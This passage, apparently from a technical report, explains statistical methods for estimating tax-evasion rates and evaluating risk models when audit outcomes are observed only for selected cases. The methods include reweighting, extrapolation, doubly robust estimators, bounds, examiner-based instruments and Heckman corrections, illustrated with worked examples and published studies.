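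Small samples are the hardest problem to solve. Henderson and colleagues calculate that measuring an error rate to within 3 percentage points takes about 975 random audits in a population the size of their simulated one, and an agency needs about as many again for each group it wants to measure separately. The IRS's samples used to include more than 2,500 returns claiming the Earned Income Tax Credit, but the redesigned samples include fewer than 500. If exactly half of such claims were wrong, a simple random sample of 2,500 would measure the error rate to within 2 percentage points, and a sample of 500 would measure it to within 4.4. The smaller samples also make detection-controlled estimation harder, because the IRS needs about 15 comparable returns for each examiner.

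Anomaly scores from unaudited returns can make a small random sample more useful for choosing audits, but they do not make the sample's estimates of compliance more precise. IRS officials told GAO that they are looking for ways to use operational audits along with random ones to estimate the tax gap. Operational audits would provide far more data, but the IRS would have to correct for how it selected them.

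## Reweighting, extrapolation and bounds

Nobody sets the probabilities of operational audits in advance, so an analyst who uses these audits to measure compliance has to estimate either those probabilities or what the missing audits would have found. Both approaches work only if outcomes are missing at random and every kind of case has some chance of an audit. Analysts who doubt that outcomes are missing at random can instead calculate a range for the true violation rate, though in audit data this range is often very wide.

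### Weighting by estimated audit probabilities

Inverse probability weighting works like the Horvitz-Thompson estimator, but the analyst estimates the audit probabilities with a model. The analyst trains this model on all cases, audited or not, to predict which ones the agency audited. Each audited case with characteristics x then gets a weight of 1/ê(x), where ê(x) is the estimated audit probability. The analyst can use the weighted cases to estimate a violation rate, test a risk model or train a new one. Amsterdam's developers also reweighted their training cases, but to balance errors between groups.

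In the 10,000-return example, a model that uses only the type of return gives each type A audit a weight of 40 and each type B audit a weight of 10. The weighted estimates are 82 × 40 = 3,280 violations in type A, or 41%, and 28 × 10 = 280 in type B, or 14%. These equal the two hit rates because every audit within a type has the same weight. Weighting makes the estimate for the whole population worse. The plain hit rate across the 400 audits is 27.5%, the weighted estimate is 35.6%, and the true rate is 10.4%. Weighting gives type A its proper 80% share of the returns but leaves the estimate for type A at more than four times the true rate.

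If the office had recorded the warning sign, the weights would remove the error:

| Type A returns | Number | Audited | Weight | Violations found | Weighted violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With warning sign | 800 | 160 | 5 | 80 | 400 |
| Without | 7,200 | 40 | 180 | 2 | 360 |
| All | 8,000 | 200 | – | 82 | 760 |

The total of 760 is exactly right, but 360 of those violations come from two audited returns. Forty audits of returns without the sign find two violations on average. About 13% of the time they would find none, and the estimate for type A would fall to 5%. About 14% of the time they would find four or more, and the estimate would be 14% or higher, at least as high as type B's true rate. The office could reduce this variation by capping the weights, but that brings back some of the bias. With a cap of 50, the two violations would count for 100 instead of 360, and the estimate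 would be 6.3%.

A common measure of this fragility is the effective sample size, the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. For type A it is 8,000²/1,300,000, or about 49, so by this measure the 200 unevenly weighted audits carry about as much information as 49 equally weighted ones. The measure can be misleading when a few weights are extreme. Bücker (2026), in *The price of a weak shadow variable*, simulated 2 million cases for which the effective sample size should have been about 96,000, but three simulated samples gave values of 88,000, 110,000 and 18,000.

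Tagliaferri, Scacciatelli and Alaimo Di Loro (2019), in *VAT tax gap prediction*, applied weighting to data on 2.3 million Italian individual firms for 2011, of which the revenue agency had audited 18,718, or 0.82%. The audited firms had declared an average tax base of about €185,000, twice the average for the others. They first trained a model to estimate each firm's probability of being audited, and it separated audited from unaudited firms with an AUC of 0.8. They then weighted the audited firms by the inverse of those probabilities and trained a second model on them to predict each firm's true tax base. On audited firms held back for testing, the second model explained 83% of the variation. It also avoided the large overestimates of the Heckman selection model, which the agency had used before.

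This is weak evidence that the correction worked, because the researchers could test the predictions only on audited firms. The 83% also overstates the model's performance, since the true base consists of what a firm declared plus what it hid, and the declared part was among the model's inputs. The method requires that audits depend only on the recorded variables. The researchers argue that the agency chooses firms using those variables, but they also note that its criteria are confidential. The AUC of 0.8 cannot show whether the requirement is met, because a model may predict audits well from turnover and sector and still miss the tips that decided which of two similar firms an inspector visited.

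### Predicting the missing outcomes

Lenders use reject inference to fill in outcomes for the applicants they turned down. Most of these methods start from a model trained on accepted applicants. An audit office can use the same methods for unaudited cases.

Extrapolation is the simplest of these methods. The analyst trains a model on the audited cases, uses it to predict the chance of a violation in each unaudited case, and adds up the predictions. In the example, a model that uses only the type predicts a 41% chance for each of the 7,800 unaudited type A returns, which adds up to 3,198 violations. With the 82 that examiners found, the total is 3,280, the same as with weighting. If the data included the warning sign, extrapolation would also give 760.

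Hard cutoff augmentation gives each unaudited case a definite label based on whether its predicted risk is above a cutoff. This can produce absurd results when many cases have the same score. With a cutoff of 50%, the office would label every unaudited type A return compliant, and type A's violation rate would be 1.0%. With a cutoff of 30%, it would label all of them violations, and the rate would be 98.5%.

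Parcelling lets the analyst adjust the predictions for hidden selection. A lender usually assumes that rejected applicants are riskier than accepted ones with the same score, whereas an audit office would assume that unaudited taxpayers are less risky than audited ones. If the office assumed that unaudited type A returns were half as likely to contain a violation as audited ones, it would estimate a rate of 21%. The correct factor is about 0.21, not 0.5, but the office can't learn this from its own file, so the accuracy of the estimate depends on the analyst's guess.

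Some lenders can check their guesses about rejected applicants against outside records. Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, recorded whether rejected mortgage applicants fell behind on any other credit product within 24 months. Such records were available for nearly all of them, and they defaulted more often than accepted applicants. A tax office might use later customs data or penalties from another agency in the same way. These records would help only if they were about as closely related to tax violations among unaudited firms as among audited ones.

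Coston and colleagues compared extrapolation with other methods in their Australian loan simulation. Models trained with predicted outcomes for unfunded applicants ranked all applicants more accurately than models trained only on funded loans. The extrapolation models were about as accurate as a reweighting method and showed smaller differences between applicants from poorer and richer regions. The researchers suggest that the reweighting method may have settled on a poor solution during training, so the comparison does not show that extrapolation is better in general. They also built the simulation so that the missing-at-random assumption held.

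*Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) provides stronger evidence because it uses data on small loans that a lender had approved at random. The researchers could therefore test each method on ordinary applicants, including those the lender would normally reject. They concluded that reject inference is difficult and has modest potential to improve a scoring model. They also found that a small correction could improve predictions considerably, but a larger one made them worse because each correction adds noise.

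They gained more from correcting a model's evaluation than from correcting its training. Their evaluation method repeatedly draws outcomes for rejected applicants from assumed probabilities and averages the resulting accuracy scores. In their results, a lender that used this method to decide how many applicants to accept increased its profit by about 8%. A tax office would also gain from learning how far to trust its model, even if it could not improve the model. However, it would have to assume probabilities for the unaudited cases, whose outcomes are the information it lacks.

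### Doubly robust estimation

Weighting depends on a good model of audits, and extrapolation on a good model of outcomes. A doubly robust estimator uses both and gives the right answer, on average and in large samples, if either model is right. Write m̂(x) for the predicted violation rate among audited cases with characteristics x. The estimated rate for the population is the average, over all cases, of

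m̂(x) + (D/ê(x)) × (Y − m̂(x)).

The formula starts from the prediction for every case. For each audited case, it adds the prediction error multiplied by the weight. Unaudited cases have D = 0, so they contribute only their prediction.

Suppose the office has recorded the warning sign, but an analyst leaves it out of one or both models. Without the sign, the outcome model predicts a 41% chance of a violation for every type A return, or 3,280 violations in total. It predicts 65.6 violations among the 160 audited returns with the sign, where examiners found 80, and 16.4 among the 40 without it, where they found 2. With the correct weights, these errors add 14.4 × 5 = 72 to the total and subtract 14.4 × 180 = 2,592, which leaves 760.

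| Audit model | Outcome model | Estimated violations in type A |
|---|---|---|
| Uses the sign | Uses the sign | 760 |
| Uses the sign | Ignores the sign | 760 |
| Ignores the sign | Uses the sign | 760 |
| Ignores the sign | Ignores the sign | 3,280 |

In the third row the weights are wrong, but they multiply prediction errors that add up to zero. More generally, if outcomes are missing at random, the error for cases with characteristics x is

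(e(x)/ê(x) − 1) × (m1(x) − m̂(x)),

the product of the two models' errors. If the true audit probability is 10% above the estimate and the predicted violation rate is 2 percentage points off, the final estimate is off by only 0.2 points. This allows analysts to use flexible machine-learning models that each make moderate errors. They usually train the two models on one part of the data and apply the formula to another, so that the models' errors do not carry over into the estimate.

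In the last row of the table, the office never recorded the sign. Neither model can use unrecorded information, so having two models does not help against hidden selection.

Ulichney and Coston extended the method to a model trained in one place and used in another, as when a national office applies one region's risk score elsewhere. They multiply each weight by a second factor that measures how much more common such cases are in the new place. They tested the estimator on records of intensive-care patients, whose outcomes were known only if a clinician ordered a laboratory test. With simulated outcomes, their estimator had the least bias in the three hospitals whose patients differed from those in the training data. With real outcomes, they could only compare the estimates with one another, because untested patients had no known outcome.

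They also tested what happens when an unrecorded variable affects both the outcome and who gets a label. Every estimator became more biased as this effect grew. The doubly robust estimator and simple weighting did best when the effect was mild or moderate, but all the methods failed when it was stronger.

### Worst-case bounds

A shadow variable can sometimes give a single estimate without the assumption that outcomes are missing at random. This is a recorded characteristic that predicts the true outcome but, given that outcome and the other recorded characteristics, is unrelated to the audit decision. A bank report that arrives after the office has closed its audit list might qualify, if the report is related to the examiners' private clues only through the violation itself. Bücker reanalysed a published credit-scoring study and a second, much larger dataset and found no usable shadow variable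 in either. When a lender scores applicants on the same characteristics to predict default, any characteristic that predicts default also influences who gets a loan. An audit office that uses every predictor it has will have the same problem.

Without such a variable, the data provide only a range. The economist Charles Manski described the widest version in 1989. In the earlier identity for the overall violation rate, e m1 + (1 − e) m0, the only unknown is m0. Setting it to 0 and then to 1 gives

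e m1 ≤ P(Y* = 1 | x) ≤ e m1 + (1 − e).

In type A, examiners found 82 violations, so at least 1.0% of the 8,000 returns break the rules. If all 7,800 unaudited returns also broke them, the total would be 7,882, or 98.5%. For type B the limits are 1.4% and 91.4%. The width of each range is 1 − e, the share of cases the agency did not audit.

The range for type B applies when the analyst does not know how the office chose its audits. An analyst who knows that the office chose them at random can use the 14% hit rate instead. The limits also assume that examiners find every violation in the returns they audit. If examiners might have missed as many violations in type B as they found, up to 56 of the 200 audited returns broke the rules, and the upper limit rises to 92.8%. The lower limit does not change, because the confirmed violations still count.

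Analysts can narrow the range by adding assumptions one at a time. For audits, a natural assumption is that unaudited cases are no riskier than audited cases of the same type, so m0 is at most m1. The upper limit then falls to the hit rate, and the ranges become 1.0% to 41% for type A and 1.4% to 14% for type B. Both ranges contain the true rate. Type B's true rate is at its upper limit because type B returns are audited by lottery, which makes audited and unaudited returns equally risky.

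The assumption is reasonable if examiners look for violations and are good at finding them, as the Senegal trial suggests they were. It fails if they avoid risky cases for other reasons. If the office audited only type A returns without the warning sign, an analyst would conclude that type A's rate is at most 5%, although it is 9.5%.

### Sensitivity analysis

Between assuming that audited and unaudited cases are alike and assuming nothing, an analyst can set a limit on how different they may be. Sensitivity analysis calculates the results under several such limits. A common version caps the odds of a violation, meaning the chance that a case breaks the rules divided by the chance that it does not. With a cap of Γ, the odds among unaudited cases may be at most Γ times higher or lower than among audited cases with the same recorded characteristics. Mansouri (2026), in *Hidden Tails*, writes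 the limits on m0 as

m1/(m1 + Γ(1 − m1)) ≤ m0 ≤ Γm1/(1 − m1 + Γm1).

When Γ is 1, outcomes are missing at random and both limits equal m1. As Γ grows, the limits approach 0 and 1, which are Manski's worst-case bounds. The table shows what each assumption implies for the example.

| Assumption | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Missing at random | 41% | 14% |
| Odds differ by at most a factor of 2 | 26.2% to 57.7% | 8.2% to 23.5% |
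| Odds differ by at most a factor of 8 | 8.8% to 83.7% | 3.2% to 52.3% |
| Factor of 8, and unaudited cases no riskier | 8.8% to 41% | 3.2% to 14% |
| Unaudited cases no riskier | 1.0% to 41% | 1.4% to 14% |
| None | 1.0% to 98.5% | 1.4% to 91.4% |
| True rate | 9.5% | 14% |

Among the unaudited type A returns, 678 of 7,800 (8.7%) break the rules, so their odds are about 0.095. Among the audited ones, the odds are 0.41/0.59, or about 0.69. The true odds ratio is therefore about 7.3, which a cap of 2 excludes. With that cap, type A's whole range lies above type B's, so an analyst would wrongly report that type A is riskier even after allowing for hidden selection. The two ranges overlap only when the cap reaches about 2.16.

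Analysts can't determine the right cap from the audit data, but people who know how examiners work can rule out some values. The odds of a violation are 19 times higher for returns with the warning sign than for returns without it. An examiner who knew roughly how much such signs matter, and how often they prompt an audit, could tell the analyst that a cap of 2 is too low.

### Bounds for risk models

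An agency may also want a range for a model's accuracy. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy, 2022) gives a general method for finding one. For each kind of case, the analyst specifies the lowest and highest plausible values of the gap m0 − m1. A gap of zero everywhere means outcomes are missing at random, and the widest possible limits give Manski's bounds. Reject inference fits the same framework because each adjustment a lender makes amounts to a claim about this gap.

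A model's average squared error is easy to bound because it is linear in each unknown rate, so the analyst can put in the worst value for each kind of case separately. The share of violators that a model flags is harder to bound because the unknown violators appear in both the numerator and the denominator, so the researchers search over all permitted gaps at once. With no assumptions, type A has between 82 and 7,882 violators and type B between 28 and 1,828. A model that flags every type A return therefore catches at least 82 of 1,910 violators (4%) and at most 7,882 of 7,910 (99.6%). The true share is 73%.

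Rambachan and colleagues applied their method to 372,346 personal loan applications at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia, which had funded about a third of them. They assumed that unfunded applicants were between one and Γ times as likely to default as funded applicants with the same recorded characteristics. With Γ at 2, the squared error of a standard credit score was between 0.138 and 0.182, compared with 0.143 if outcomes were missing at random. With Γ at 1.5, its AUC was between 0.575 and 0.705, so the score could be anywhere from barely useful to fairly good.

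They also asked whether the score was less accurate for poorer applicants. Assuming outcomes were missing at random, its squared error was 0.169 for applicants with below-median incomes and 0.136 for the rest. The ranges for the two groups began to overlap only when Γ reached 1.69, the breakdown value. To dismiss the difference, one would have to argue that unfunded applicants were at least 1.69 times as likely to default as similar funded ones. An analyst of audit data would have to reverse the ratio that Γ caps, because unaudited cases are usually less likely to contain violations than audited ones. In type A, audited returns are 4.7 times as likely to contain a violation as unaudited ones, so the cap would have to be at least 4.7.

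Bounds can also show whether an agency should replace its current rule. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, study the frontier between fairness and accuracy. A rule is on the frontier if no other rule improves fairness or either group's accuracy without worsening another of these three measures. If outcomes are missing at random and overlap holds, the data determine the frontier exactly. Without the missing-at-random assumption, they measure accuracy by the share of wrong decisions in each group and fairness by the difference between the groups' selection rates. They fill in every missing outcome with the value that makes the current rule right. If the current rule still falls short of the frontier, they can construct one replacement that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes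 are.

This guarantee will rarely help a tax office. Suppose the current rule flags every type A return as a violation. Clearing these returns instead would correct 118 errors on returns that auditors found compliant. It would also create 82 errors on returns where they found violations, and could create up to 7,800 more on unaudited returns. Switching the decision for a type of case is certain to help only if more than half of all cases of that type, audited or not, are known mistakes. An agency that audits 1% of returns will never meet that condition, but a lender that funds most applicants might. Liu and colleagues describe their paper as preliminary and have not yet published an application to real data.

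### Tail risk and which cases to audit next

A model can be accurate on average and still make large errors on a few people. Mansouri derives bounds on a model's average error among the worst-predicted cases, such as the worst 5%, assuming the odds of the outcome differ by at most Γ between observed and hidden cases.

One test used loans from the American lender LendingClub whose repayment outcomes were all known. Mansouri hid about 55% of the outcomes in 20 different ways, letting the odds differ by up to a factor of 3, and compared the tail errors of three models. With the correct cap of 3, the analysis correctly ranked 37 of 60 pairs of models for the worst 5% and left the other 23 undecided. When it assumed that outcomes were missing at random, it ranked all 120 pairs across two definitions of the tail and got 16 wrong. With any tested cap below 2, the estimated ranges never contained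 the true tail error. Even with the correct cap, they contained it in only 11 to 14 of the 20 trials until Mansouri widened them to allow for sampling error.

Another analysis covered 390,644 real applications to the lender from 2012, of which 53,367 became loans with known outcomes. Among the loans, a model that gave extra weight to defaults had the lowest tail error. Among all applicants, two of the three rankings between models reversed, even assuming that outcomes were missing at random. This result depends heavily on extrapolation because 180,903 applicants had credit scores below the lender's minimum of 660, and none of them received a loan.

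The bounds also show which hidden outcomes would be most useful to learn. For a given model, Mansouri ranks unaudited cases by

(width of the range for m0) × (change in the model's error if the outcome changes) ÷ (cost of the audit).

For tail risk, the middle term counts only the part of each error that exceeds a threshold. A case ranks low if its outcome is nearly certain or if the model would be about equally wrong either way. In the example with a cap of 8, m0 lies between 8% and 85% for type A and between 2% and 57% for type B. Suppose the office's model predicts 41% for type A and 14% for type B, and the office wants to know the model's average squared error. Whether a type A return breaks the rules changes the squared error by only 0.18, because 41% is close to 50%, compared with 0.72 for type B. If audits cost the same, auditing a type B return therefore removes almost three times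 as much uncertainty about the model's error. If the office wants to know the violation rates themselves, only the width of the range matters, so it should start with type A, which has the wider range.

In the tests with hidden loan outcomes, revealing about 16% of them in this order removed a median of 61% of the uncertainty about the tail error, compared with 16% when the same number were revealed at random. When Mansouri also retrained the model after each batch, its final tail error on new loans was slightly lower than with random selection (0.854 versus 0.868), but its average error was slightly higher.

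The method suits audits better than lending, because an office can still audit a return it passed over. The ranking is optimal only for a fixed model and threshold, and it assumes that the results for the newly audited group are known exactly, which requires many audits. Random selection is still necessary, because hidden selection reappears if examiners choose freely among the type B returns at the top of the list. If the office draws returns by lot within each kind of case, it can also use the results to estimate the violation rate among those it leaves unaudited.

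### Are the bounds too wide to use?

A range from 1.0% to 98.5% is almost useless to a manager, and this is a fair criticism of worst-case bounds on audit data. The Australian bank knew the outcomes of a third of its applications, but many tax offices audit fewer than one return in a hundred, so their worst-case range is at least 99 points wide. The width shows how much a single figure such as 41% depends on the assumption that unaudited cases resemble audited ones, and is not due to a flaw in the calculation.

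Narrower ranges are more useful, but only if the added assumption is true. In the example, the cap of 2 gave a clear comparison of the two types, but the comparison was wrong. The breakdown value is therefore often more informative than any one range, because it gives examiners a concrete question to discuss, such as whether the odds of a violation could be less than half as high for unaudited returns as for similar audited ones. They clearly could be if an office chooses audits by a sign as strong as the one in the example, so that office's comparison of the two types proves little.

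Bounds alone also don't determine what an office should do. Rambachan and colleagues show that the rule that minimizes the worst possible loss compares a weighted average of the lower and upper limits with a threshold. If the stakes on both sides are equal, this average is the midpoint. In every row of the example's table that gives ranges, type A has the higher midpoint, so even this cautious rule would rate type A as riskier, although type B has the higher true rate.

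A small lottery would provide that information. If the office drew 200 type A returns at random and examiners found the expected 19 violations, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 5% to 14%. That interval is narrower than any type A range in the table and needs no cap. Bounds are most useful where a lottery is impossible, as with old records an office can no longer add to, and for deciding which kinds of case a lottery should cover first.

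## Using differences between auditors, offices and dates

An agency that has never chosen audits at random may still have audited some returns for reasons unrelated to the taxpayer. One examiner may be stricter than another, one office may have more staff, or a hiring freeze may leave jobs unfilled for a year. If such a difference changes who gets audited without changing who breaks the rules, the returns that one examiner skipped resemble returns that another audited, and the second examiner's findings help estimate what the first would have found. Economists call the source of the difference an instrument.

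Suppose the office in the 10,000-return example splits its 8,000 type A returns at random between two examiners. Each gets 400 returns with the warning sign and 3,600 without it. The lenient examiner audits 80 with the sign and 20 without, and finds 41 violations. The strict examiner does the same and then audits 400 more, 40 with the sign and 360 without, for a total of 500 audits and 79 violations. Their hit rates, 41% and 15.8%, are both above type A's true violation rate of 9.5%. But the strict examiner found 38 more violations in 400 more audits, which is 9.5%, so comparing the two examiners gives the true rate even though nobody recorded the sign.

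The result depends on how the strict examiner chooses the extra returns. If 320 of them had the sign and 80 did not, they would contain 164 violations, again a rate of 41%. Extra audits show the violation rate among the returns they reach. A manager deciding whether to hire another examiner needs that rate, but it equals the rate for all taxpayers only if the extra audits cover a representative sample of taxpayers.

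### Whether the comparison is fair

This method requires examiners to differ in whom they audit, which is easy to check from the data. The differences can be small, however. For example, IRS classifiers had little room to differ in fiscal 2013 because they forwarded 91% of the returns they reviewed, but the local managers who then chose among those returns had more.

Cases must also reach examiners as if at random, at least among cases with the same recorded characteristics. Courts often come close to this when they assign defendants to judges, but tax managers may give difficult returns to their best examiners, and offices cover areas with different industries. A clear difference between the recorded characteristics of examiners' cases is evidence against random assignment, but cases that look similar on file may still differ in ways that nobody recorded. The assignment also has to happen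 before anyone decides whether to audit. Randomly assigning cases already picked for audit helps to estimate detection rates, but it provides no information about returns that nobody picked.

The examiner must affect the recorded outcome only through the decision to audit. This holds automatically in Chen and colleagues' set-up, where an audit always reveals the truth. But real examiners differ in skill, as Feinstein found at the IRS. If the strict examiner above hurried through 500 audits and found only three quarters of the violations, the file would contain about 59 violations instead of 79. The violation rate estimated from the extra audits would then be below 5%, half the true rate. Comparing offices adds another problem, because taxpayers who know that their local office is strict may cheat less. Comparing two examiners in the same office is better, because taxpayers do not know who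 will read their returns.

Some methods also assume that the stricter examiner would audit every return that the more lenient one would. This assumption fails if one examiner looks for unreported cash and the other for inflated expenses. The data cannot confirm it, because only one examiner decides on each return.

Dates can serve as instruments too. If an agency loses a third of its auditors, similar returns filed a year apart have different chances of being audited. But taxpayers may notice and declare less, and managers may drop whole categories of audit, so a staffing cut is a less reliable instrument than random assignment.

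### Exact answers and ranges from several examiners

Chen and colleagues worked out what an analyst can learn when several decision-makers handle similar cases. With Z for the examiner, their exact formula is

P(Y* = 1 | x) = Cov(DY, Z | x) / Cov(D, Z | x),

where DY is 1 for a violation that an audit found and 0 for every other case. With two examiners, this is the number of extra violations divided by the number of extra audits, adjusted for any difference in caseload.

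The formula needs one more assumption, which Chen and colleagues prove is both necessary and sufficient. Among cases with the same recorded characteristics, the unrecorded information may be related to the violation rate or to how much the choice of examiner affects the chance of an audit, but not to both. This holds if the data include everything that predicts violations, or if every examiner reacts to the warning sign by adding the same number of percentage points to the chance of an audit. The strict examiner who added 10 points for every return, with or without the sign, met the second condition. An examiner who spends spare time on the next most suspicious returns does not, so the researchers consider the assumption too strong for much practical work.

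Without it, the data give only a range. Each examiner's data give worst-case limits, as in the previous section, and the true rate must lie inside all of them, so an analyst takes the highest lower limit and the lowest upper limit. For type A, the lenient examiner's audits give 1.0% to 98.5% and the strict examiner's give 2.0% to 89.5%, so the combined range is 2.0% to 89.5%. If the examiners follow a consistent order of strictness, the range is as wide as the share of returns that the strictest one leaves unaudited. The range can be narrower if examiners look for different things, because one may supply the lower limit and another the upper.

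Chen and colleagues then used these results to train models on 10,459 approved home loans with known repayment outcomes. They assigned each loan at random to one of 10 simulated bank officers and hid the outcomes of the loans that the officer declined. The officers' decisions depended partly on a variable hidden from the models. Reweighting by recorded characteristics did about as well as ignoring the selection. The new methods did better, and their advantage grew as the hidden variable became more important. Training on the ranges beat the exact formula even when the exact formula's assumption held, perhaps because dividing one small estimated quantity by another is unstable. Tax audits reveal far fewer outcomes than the simulated officers did. When audit rates are low, the middle of the range is close to 50% for every kind of return, so a model trained on the ranges has little to learn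 from.

### Contraction

Contraction compares a model with human decision-makers without estimating missing outcomes. Lakkaraju and colleagues proposed it in 2017 for bail decisions. The analyst starts with the defendants released by the most lenient judges, since their outcomes are known, and removes those the model rates riskiest, as if they had been jailed, until the release rate falls to that of a stricter judge. If the remaining defendants reoffend or miss court at a lower rate than those the stricter judge released, the model outperformed that judge.

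Kleinberg and colleagues used the method in their bail study. In the journal version, they estimated that an algorithm could cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% without more crime. These estimates come from simulations that cover every defendant, so they also depend on predicted outcomes for people whom judges jailed, which makes them less reliable than the contraction results. According to Chen and colleagues, Bertsimas and Fazel-Zarandi extended the approach to immigration detention in 2022, using differences in release rates between facilities.

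For audits, the analyst starts with the strictest office instead of the most lenient judge, because audits are what reveal outcomes. Suppose two offices each receive 1,000 comparable returns. The larger office audits 200 and finds 60 violations. The smaller one audits 50 and finds 25. The analyst then:

1. ranks the larger office's 200 audited returns by the model's score;
2. keeps the 50 with the highest scores;
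3. counts the violations that auditors found among them;
4. compares that number with 25.

If the 50 returns contain 32 violations, the model's selections yielded 7 more violations than the smaller office's examiners found in the same number of audits. Every outcome was observed in an audit, but the gap between 64% and 50% is only about 1.4 standard errors, so it could easily be chance. Detecting a true gap of that size 80% of the time would take about 190 audits on each side.

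The model also benefits from the larger office's examiners, who had already removed 800 less suspicious returns. If 100 of the 1,000 returns contain violations, a model that scored returns at random would find about 5 violations in 50 audits chosen from the whole pile, but about 15 in 50 chosen from the 200 audited returns. The test therefore supports using the model to choose among returns that examiners have flagged, but not to replace the examiners. Used alone, the model might pick returns that neither office audited, for which the test has no outcomes.

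The comparison can also understate the model's performance. If the smaller office specialises in cash businesses that the larger one ignores, the smaller office's best finds have no counterpart among the 200 returns. If the larger office hurries its audits, some of the model's correct choices will be recorded as clean.

### Heckman's two equations

Heckman's selection model was the standard correction long before machine-learning researchers took up the problem. Chudý, Gábik and colleagues (2020), in *Searching for gaps*, applied it to Slovak company tax. One equation describes which firms the agency audits, and another describes how much tax each firm evades:

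S* = XSβS + εS, and the agency audits the firm if S* is above 0;

Y* = XOβO + εO, observed only for audited firms.

XS and XO are recorded characteristics. The errors εS and εO stand for everything unrecorded, including the boat in the driveway. The model assumes that they follow a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ, and that εO has standard deviation σ. If ρ is positive, the unrecorded things that attract auditors also go with more evasion. The average evasion among audited firms is then

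XOβO + ρσλ, where λ = φ(XSβS)/Φ(XSβS).

Here φ is the height of the standard normal curve at a given point, Φ is the area under the curve to the left of that point, and Φ(XSβS) is the audit probability. The term ρσλ is the selection bias. It grows as audits become rarer, because a firm that is picked despite a low chance of being audited must have looked very suspicious. With an audit probability of 10%, λ is about 1.75, and with 2.5% it is about 2.34. If ρ is 0.5 and σ is €10,000, audited firms with a 2.5% audit probability evade about €11,700 more on average than all firms with that probability.

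An analyst first fits the audit equation to all firms, then calculates λ for each audited firm and adds it to the evasion equation as an extra variable. The coefficient on λ estimates ρσ. To predict evasion for the whole population, the analyst leaves out the λ term.

The best way to separate selection from evasion is to use an instrument, a variable that belongs in the audit equation but not in the evasion equation, such as the number of auditors in the local office. Without one, the correction depends entirely on the curvature of λ. Because λ is nearly linear over much of its range, the analyst can hardly tell it from a linear combination of the other variables.

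More recent versions don't assume a normal distribution. Khan and colleagues estimate the audit equation first, then compare audited cases that had similar chances of selection, so the selection effect is roughly the same across them. Their model still requires the unrecorded factors to be independent of everything recorded.

### The model on Slovak and Italian audits

The Slovak researchers had 3,251 audits of small and medium-sized firms for 2014 to 2016. In more than half, the firm never responded. Removing these audits and cleaning the data further left 1,126. Auditors found nothing wrong in 43% of the completed audits. The researchers fitted the models to the 1,126 audited firms and 5,000 unaudited ones, then predicted evasion for nearly 200,000 firms a year. The table shows the estimated gap, which is the share of company tax due that firms did not pay.

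| Method | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale up the average audited firm | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| Scale up within sectors, regions and other groups | 82% | 79% | 80% |
| Ordinary regression, no correction for selection | 20% | 19% | 44% |
| Heckman, normal errors | 14% | 15% | 37% |
| Heckman, without the normal curve | 25% | 23% | 34% |
| Heckman, small evasion recorded as zero | 26% | 24% | 34% |

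The 2015 estimate falls from 88% to 15% depending on the method. Ordinary regression already gives 19%, so most of that drop does not come from Heckman's correction. Regression takes into account that most firms are much smaller than the audited ones. It also predicts the logarithm of evasion, and the researchers converted the results back without adjusting for the few firms with very large amounts. Omitting that adjustment tends to lower the total, but they defend the choice with a simulation in which the adjustment did not improve predictions.

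Chudý and colleagues prefer the last version, which assumes that auditors ignore evasion of less than about €4. For 2015 it estimated a gap of 52% among audited firms, close to the actual 53%, while the next best model estimated 30%. But this checks the model against the same firms used to train it, and its estimates of ρ were not statistically significant. The coefficients of the normal and flexible versions did not differ significantly, yet estimated unpaid tax in 2015 was €206 million under the normal version and €362 million under the flexible one.

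The instrument is the weakest part of the study. An automatic procedure selected 11 variables that helped predict audits but not evasion, and the researchers admit that they have hardly any intuitive explanation for the split. A variable that fails to improve predictions from 1,126 audits may still affect evasion. The researchers also estimate that auditing the 1,500 biggest evaders of 2015 would have raised more than four times the nearly €30 million that the actual audits raised, but no audits have tested that list.

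The Italian revenue agency also used Heckman's model. The weighting study by Tagliaferri and colleagues replaced the model's two linear equations with boosted decision trees, which allow for curves and interactions. This raised the explained variation in audited firms' true tax base from 66% to 83%, yet both methods estimated that about 30% of income in the wider population was hidden. The new method also dropped the correlation between the errors of the two equations, so it no longer allowed for selection on unobserved factors, as Heckman's model does.

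### When every examiner agrees

None of these methods works for cases that no examiner would ever audit. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest treating examiners' agreement not to audit such cases as information. They fit a model of past decisions, find the cases with less than a 5% chance of an audit, and use the experts' judgement as the outcome. For the rest, they use real outcomes, reweighted if necessary.

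They tried this on Allegheny County hotline data covering 83,311 reports about 47,305 children. On the real data, the added labels made almost no difference to overall accuracy, because call workers seldom agreed strongly that a report needed no investigation. In their simulation, the added labels corrected the model's poor extrapolation, which testing on investigated reports alone did not reveal.

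De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021), in *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, study data in which only one expert judged each case. They train a model to predict the experts' decisions and measure how strongly each expert's past decisions influence each prediction. If many experts' decisions influence a confident prediction, the researchers infer that those experts agree. If only one or two experts' decisions do, the prediction may reflect personal habit. The researchers warn that experts may share the same mistakes or prejudices, and that the data alone cannot rule this out.

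The method suits doctors better than tax offices. A doctor who orders no test usually thinks the patient is healthy, whereas an examiner who skips a return may think the debt would be hard to collect. Inspectors in Senegal skipped almost all very small firms so they could spend their time elsewhere. Low audit rates make the problem worse. In the 10,000-return example, type A's audit probability is 2.5%, below the 5% cutoff, so the method would label all 7,800 unaudited type A returns compliant and estimate a violation rate of 1.0%. Type B's audit probability is 10%, so its estimate would stay at 14%. The method would rank the two types correctly, but only because examiners audit type A less often.

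### Italian returns audited late

Battaglini and colleagues use audit dates instead of differences between examiners. Since a return does not change after filing, they treat the results of audits in the fourth and fifth years, the last in which the Italian agency can act, as what it would have found by auditing the same returns earlier.

The returns came from sole proprietors and covered 2007 to 2012. The 2024 published version includes 257,701 audits, down from 405,115 in the 2022 working paper. For the published version, the researchers trained a random forest on 161,940 audited returns, with about 250 characteristics each, and tested it on 40,553 others. One model predicted the evasion auditors would detect, and another the amount the agency would recover. The researchers set the recovered amount to zero if the taxpayer appealed, did not respond or paid only part, which happened in about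 half of cases.

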